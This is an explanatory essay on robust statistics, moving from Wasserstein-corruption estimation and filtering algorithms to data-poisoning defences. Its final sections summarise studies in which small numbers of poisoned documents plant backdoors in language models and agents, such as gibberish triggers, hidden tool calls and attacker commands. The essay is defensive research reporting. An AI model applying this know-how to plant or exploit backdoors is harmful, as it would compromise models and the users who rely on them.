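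In this setting, Bob can report the ordinary average, because Alice can shift the mean by at most ε. She can change second moments more, because squaring magnifies the effect of moving a point far. Suppose she moves one in every 10,000 points from 0 to 100. The W₁ distance between the original and altered distributions is 0.01, but the average square rises by 1. If she instead moves one in every million points from 0 to 10,000, the W₁ distance is still 0.01, but the average square rises by 100.

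To extend resilience, Zhu and colleagues needed a replacement for deletion. They noticed that deleting a tail has the same effect on the mean as moving the tail's mass inward to the mean of what remains, so they defined a "friendly" perturbation for W₁ in terms of moving points inward. For a chosen function f, such as the squared position along some direction, each point may move only so that its value of f gets closer to the new average of f, without overshooting, and the average distance moved must be at most η.

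Any two distributions within W₁ distance η of each other share a friendly midpoint. To construct it, we move the points of p₁ towards their places in p₂ and stop each one where its value of f is closest to a chosen level m. If m = 5, a point whose value would go from 2 to 9 stops at 5, while one whose value would go from 7 to 9 stays at 7. For a suitable m, the values at the stopped points average exactly m. Compared with either p₁ or p₂, each point's value has moved towards m or stayed the same, so the stopped distribution is a friendly perturbation of both.

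From here the earlier argument carries over. Call a distribution resilient for second moments if no friendly perturbation changes the average square in any direction by more than ρ. Two such distributions that are close in W₁ have second moments within 2ρ of each other, and the minimum distance functional has an error of at most 2ρ. If the kth moments are at most σₖᵏ in every direction, for some k above 2, the error is at most of order

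σₖ^(1 + 1/(k − 1)) ε^(1 − 1/(k − 1)).

With σₖ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.1 for k = 3 and about 0.05 for k = 4. Zhu and colleagues show that this order is the best possible. The error never exceeds the order of σₖ², however large ε becomes, because the assumption already limits the second moment. With outliers, by contrast, the error can be arbitrarily large if they are a majority of the data.

The W₁ distance between a sample and the distribution it came from shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so in 100 dimensions Bob would need about 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data to halve it. Zhu and colleagues weaken the distance again by comparing only the averages of linear functions and of functions that are zero up to a threshold and linear beyond it. For k = 3, they then need on the order of d/ε² or 1/ε⁴ samples, whichever is larger.

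They also give an efficient method for estimating second moments under W₁ corruption, which they describe as the first. Bob moves the observed points as little as possible to make their fourth moments bounded in every direction, then reports the second moments of the moved points. Finding the smallest such move is hard in general. Sum-of-squares programming, which replaces hard polynomial problems with solvable convex ones, makes it tractable if the moment bound has a proof of a suitable algebraic form. The method needs about (d log d)² samples, rather than a number linear in d.

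Regression under W₁ corruption requires a limit R on the length of the coefficient vector. If a slope is 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the input changes the prediction by 10. Without a limit, the loss can therefore be infinite even when the inputs are Gaussian and the outputs have no noise. With bounded third moments and R at least 1, the excess loss is of order R^(5/2)√ε + R⁴ε², ignoring the scale of the data. The first term is more than 300 times as large for R = 10 as for R = 1, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the coefficients are small.

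### Newer results on Wasserstein corruption

*Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) credits Zhu and colleagues, and Liu and Loh, with starting the study of Wasserstein contamination. The paper studies how to recover a whole probability density from data corrupted in this way.

For regression, *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) obtains much smaller errors against a weaker adversary. It measures corruption by the 2-Wasserstein distance, the square root of the average squared distance that mass travels. Moving one point in 10,000 by 100 units counts as 0.01 in W₁ but 1 in this distance, so Alice can no longer do great damage with a few long moves while keeping the measured corruption small.

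The best possible excess loss is then of order ε² times a condition number. With a single output, this number is 1, plus the squared length of the coefficient vector, plus the ratio of the noise variance to the smallest mean square of the inputs in any direction. For a slope of 2 and a ratio of 1, it is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so with ε = 0.1 the unavoidable excess loss is roughly 0.06. Large coefficients still increase the excess loss, but Bob doesn't need to know a limit on them beforehand.

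Ordinary least squares achieves this order when ε is small enough for the problem at hand. But Nietert and Kuhn show that, for any fixed ε, its loss can be arbitrarily large even among problems with a modest condition number. They also show that distributionally robust optimization, a popular method that minimizes the worst loss over all distributions near the observed one, achieves the best order when there are only a few outputs. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, its worst-case excess loss can be at least ten times too large, ignoring constants, because it minimizes total loss, including the part no predictor could avoid.

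Two alternatives achieve the best order in every case. One minimizes the worst excess loss instead of the worst total loss. The other is ordinary least squares with a penalty of ε² times the square of the coefficient matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Both are practical to compute, unlike the general search for a nearest distribution.

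*Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) instead uses Wasserstein distance to measure the error in recovering the whole distribution. The corruption is again a share of outliers. The corresponding version of resilience requires that deleting a small fraction of the data move the whole distribution, not just its mean, by at most ρ.

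## Can these estimates be computed, and do they protect trained models?

Bob's search for a resilient subset takes exponential time, but when the good data have bounded variance, a much faster method can estimate the mean with an error of order σ√ε. In 2018, researchers applied this method to training simple models and greatly reduced the damage from outliers. Language models are harder to protect, because a few hundred poisoned documents in a vast training set can plant a hidden behaviour.

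### Filtering

Bob starts by giving every point a weight of 1. He then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean and the covariance matrix, which determines the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is largest.
3. If that variance is below a threshold somewhat above σ², stop and report the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and multiply its weight by 1 − (score / highest score).

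In the 10,000-dimensional example, the outliers make up 10% of the points and lie 90 from the contaminated mean along Alice's direction, so each has a score of 8,100. The good points are about 10 from that mean and have an average score of about 101. The variance in this direction is 0.1 × 8,100 + 0.9 × 101, or about 901, compared with 1 for the good data alone. One round of downweighting removes all the outliers and about 1% of the good points' weight. If the sample is large, the remaining variance is close to 1 in every direction, and Bob stops.

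The good points never lose much weight, even when Alice makes the job harder. In Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm, Bob downweights points only while the total score is at least four times the most the good points could contribute. Since each point loses weight in proportion to its score, at most a quarter of the lost weight comes from good points. The good points therefore lose at most a third as much weight as the outliers, which start with a total weight of only εn. With 10% corruption, the good points lose at most 3.3% of the total weight. Each round eliminates the highest-scoring point, so Bob needs at most n rounds.

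### Why a small variance is enough

Some outliers may remain when Bob stops, but they can no longer shift his estimate much. The good points and the points he has kept both have bounded variance, so both sets are resilient. The overlap argument then shows that his error is of order σ√ε.

Suppose Alice tries to escape the filter by splitting her outliers into 1,000 equal groups. She places each group 100 away from the mean, in a direction perpendicular to all the others. Each group is 0.01% of the data and adds about 1 to the variance in its direction, so a filter with a threshold of 2 would keep every outlier. But each group shifts the mean by only 0.01, and the 1,000 perpendicular shifts combine to 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, compared with a shift of 10 in her original attack.

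Bob has replaced a condition on an enormous number of subsets with a condition on one number, the largest variance. A computer can find that number quickly even in 10,000 dimensions.

### The core of a resilient set

A resilient set may contain a few distant points that make its variance large, so bounded variance is a stronger assumption than resilience. But Steinhardt and colleagues show that if a set is (ρ, 1/2)-resilient, at least half of its points form a core whose variance is at most 288ρ²/γ in every direction. Here γ measures how strongly convex the norm is, or roughly how round its unit ball is. For Euclidean distance, γ = 1.

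This is easy to prove in a single direction, because one can discard the points farthest out. But each direction has its own extreme points, and discarding them for every direction in a 10,000-dimensional space might leave nothing. The theorem guarantees that one set of deletions works for all directions at once, with a constant that doesn't depend on the dimension. The proof treats the choice of core as a game against an opponent who picks directions, then uses sums with random signs to turn a bound on average distances into a bound on average squared distances. The corresponding claims for third moments and for norms that are not strongly convex are false, because in both cases the bound has to grow with the dimension.

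Bob can treat the good points outside the core as if Alice had added them, and look for a large set with bounded variance. Giving up half the good points would leave him with a minority of the data, so Steinhardt and his coauthors also prove a version that gives up only an η fraction. If ρ is of order η^(1 − 1/k) for some k above 2, the larger core's variance is bounded by a constant. For k = 2, the bound grows like log(1/η).

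This leads to a polynomial-time algorithm with error O(σ√ε) for any ε up to 1/4. The algorithm is more elaborate than the filter above. It tries to reconstruct each point as an average of many others and downweights the points it reconstructs badly. It also works when only a fraction α of the data is good, with error of order σ/α and success probability of order α.

Fast algorithms can give worse results than exhaustive search. Exhaustive search becomes more accurate when the good data have thinner tails, but a filter that checks only for bounded variance does not. With bounded fourth moments and 1% corruption, the filter's error is about three times that of exhaustive search, ignoring constants. The filter can avoid this loss if the covariance is known to be the identity, because its variance threshold can then be just above 1. Without such knowledge, the algorithms that achieved errors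 smaller than √ε in 2017 and 2018 relied on sum-of-squares methods, which require heavy computation. For low-rank approximation, the efficient method may need 15 times as many directions as the best summary.

### Why the algorithm does not get stuck

Bob wants the weights that make the largest variance as small as possible, subject to a cap on each point's weight. The problem is not convex, so a mixture of two good solutions can be a bad one. If half the points are at 0 and half at 10, either half alone has zero variance, but together they have a variance of 25. An algorithm that improves the weights in small steps could end up at a local minimum that isn't the best solution.

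In *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) studied the stationary points of this problem, where no small change in the weights reduces the variance to first order. They proved that when ε is below one third, the variance at every stationary point is at most ((1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε))² times the minimum.

The proof is short. Take ε = 10%, let the good data have variance 1, and let s² be Bob's largest variance. At a stationary point, Bob gains nothing by shifting weight towards the good points. Along his worst direction, their average squared distance from his mean must therefore be at least s². That average is also at most 1 plus the squared distance between the two means, which the overlap argument limits to (s + 1)/√8. Hence

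s² ≤ 1 + (s + 1)²/8,

which gives s ≤ 9/7. Bob's variance is at most 1.65 and his error at most 0.81σ, compared with 0.71σ for exhaustive search.

At 30% corruption, the variance can be 49 times the minimum, and from one third onwards there is no limit. Suppose a third of the data is at −1, a third is at 0, and Alice's third is at one million. If Bob has discarded the points at −1, the mean of the points he keeps is 500,000. He is then stuck, because the points he kept are all 500,000 away from that mean and the discarded points are 500,001 away, so bringing back a few discarded points only increases the variance.

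He avoids this problem by starting with equal weights on all the points. His mean is then about 333,000, and Alice's group has by far the highest score. Zhu and colleagues show that filtering from equal weights, with suitable step sizes, works for every ε below one half, which is the largest range possible. At 10% corruption, they bound the variance at 2.8 times that of the good data, so the error is at most about 0.95σ.

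The scores in the filter are an example of what they call a generalized quasi-gradient. Let F be the quantity Bob wants to make small, q his current weights and p the good data. A scoring rule g is a generalized quasi-gradient if, for some constant C,

E_q[g] ≤ E_p[g] implies F(q) ≤ C · F(p).

So whenever F(q) is too large, the good data have a lower average score than the whole dataset does under Bob's current weights. He can bring his weights closer to the good data by moving weight from high-scoring points to low-scoring ones, even though he doesn't know which points are good.

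This idea also works for problems such as linear regression, where some stationary points are arbitrarily bad even when ε is tiny. A suitable scoring rule still exists and gives an efficient algorithm with error O(ε). For Gaussian inputs, however, the proof only works when the corrupted fraction is below about 0.1%.

### Spam filters and drug data

While this theory was developing, Steinhardt also studied how well ordinary data cleaning protects a classifier. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated approximate limits on the damage any attack could do to a linear classifier trained on data that an outlier detector had cleaned. They assumed that training and test error are close and that cleaning does little harm to the good data.

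With a detector that used the true centre of each class, no attempted attack on two image datasets raised the test error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data. The calculated limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, poisoning 3% of the data raised the error from 12% to 23%. In practice, a detector has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. When the detector did this, the error on one of the image datasets reached 40% with 30% poisoned data, so the detector itself needs protection.

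Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then evaded several common detectors by adding 3% poisoned data, raising a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. As with Alice's outliers, each poisoned point could look normal on its own, even though together the points caused the increase in error.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2018) applied filtering to the training process. The method trains a model as usual, then computes each training point's gradient, which describes how strongly and in what direction the point pulls on the model's parameters. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the points with the highest scores along it, and trains the model again. Outliers have a large effect on the model only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction, which produces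 high variance along that direction.

Their theorem assumes that, for any parameters, the good points' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction. With probability at least 90%, the algorithm then finds parameters where the true average gradient is of order σ√ε or smaller, regardless of dimension. Such a model is nearly the best possible when the loss is convex and the set of parameters is bounded, but a neural network that meets the same bound may still be a poor model.

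The experiments used ridge regression and support vector machines, two kinds of linear model. The drug dataset had 3,084 training points with 410 features each, and the task was to predict how active a compound is. The spam dataset had 4,137 training emails from Enron, with 5,116 features each. The six baselines included training without any defence, and removing the points with the largest losses or gradients.

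On drug data with added outliers equal to 10% of the clean data, *Sever* had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 without added outliers. On spam data with 1% outliers, its worst error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the baselines and 3% on clean data. Some baselines did worse than no defence on the regression tasks because they removed mostly good points.

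With 3% outliers, *Sever*'s worst error on spam rose to 13.53%. Diakonikolas and colleagues traced this to outliers that the model classified correctly at first. These had zero gradient, so the filter missed them until other outliers were removed. A third round of filtering cut the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had succeeded. But they added that round after seeing those attacks succeed, so this result is weaker evidence than the one at 1%.

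The experiments also differ from what the theorem covers. They removed a fixed share of points in a fixed number of rounds, and they used the true corrupted fraction to set that share. The theorem requires roughly d/ε samples, or about 500,000 emails for the spam data at 1% corruption. *Sever* worked better in practice than the theory guarantees, but only on two real datasets and with simple models.

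### Poisoned language models

Much recent work on data poisoning concerns backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more data, as developers commonly do, but kept the number of poisoned documents fixed.

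Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on the attack's success.

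*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs designed to plant a hidden tool call in an AI agent. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Attacks often succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

In robust mean estimation, by contrast, adding clean data protects the mean, because the error bound of order σ√(m/n) shrinks when the number of outliers m stays fixed and the total n grows. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned fraction ε was 0.0000016, which in a mean would give a negligible error of order σ√ε, or about 0.0013σ.

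The theorems limit the average loss on the true distribution, so the backdoors do not contradict them. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model can have a very low average loss and still misbehave every time the trigger appears. As in the regression with the swimming pools, accuracy on the rest of the data cannot reveal the mistake. Even when ε is small, the theorems therefore give developers little assurance about rare inputs.

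The share of poisoned data does matter for some attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text that gave them a general liking for a chosen person, country or religion. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which has the same 40% share of poisoned data. A plausible explanation is that clean data counteract a general attitude but rarely counteract a backdoor, because they don't contain its trigger.

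More complicated behaviour also seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned models' pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for a trigger to make the largest agent run an attacker's command. When the trigger was an ordinary file path, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 93% of prompts.

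With a rarer trigger, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts in a single run with 0.1% of the data poisoned. The success rate fell to 1.4% when the poison was cut to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data. Because the total amount of data stayed the same, this experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. It does show that clean training after pretraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, which Souly and colleagues had not tested.

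Recent theory still describes poisoning by the fraction of training data that is poisoned. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simple high-dimensional model with squared loss. In this model, a larger poisoned fraction strengthens the response to a weak trigger but can reduce the response to a strong one, so the fraction alone does not determine the harm. The formal results assume a fixed fraction above zero, whereas 250 documents make up a fraction that approaches zero as the dataset grows.

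### Variance in learned representations

To use filtering on a language model, a defender would have to turn each document into a list of numbers, such as its gradient or the model's internal representation of it. The lists for the good documents would need bounded variance in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues found this plausible for their two datasets, but noted that real data often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest.

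This can make the filter nearly useless. Suppose the good data in the 10,000-dimensional example had a standard deviation of 30 in just one direction. Bob would have to set his threshold above 900, so in any other direction Alice could raise the variance to almost 900 and shift the mean by almost 10 without triggering the filter. Bob could instead judge each direction by its own normal variance, but he would need to know or robustly estimate the covariance, which takes stronger assumptions. If he takes the representation from a model trained on the poisoned data, Alice may have influenced that too.

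Draganov and colleagues tested SPECTRE, a defence of this general kind that applies robust statistics to learned representations. They used a separate model to represent the examples, removed the suspicious ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on the rest. GPT-4.1 Mini then named the attacker's target in 36% to 82% of answers, depending on the target, when asked for its favourite in the relevant category. When they instead deleted a random tenth of the data, the range was 36% to 78%.

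SPECTRE therefore did no better than deleting examples at random, but no filter could have passed this test, because every example in these datasets came from the attacker and there were no good data to keep. The guarantees for filtering hold only when most of the data are clean, and even the methods that return a list of candidate answers require some good data.
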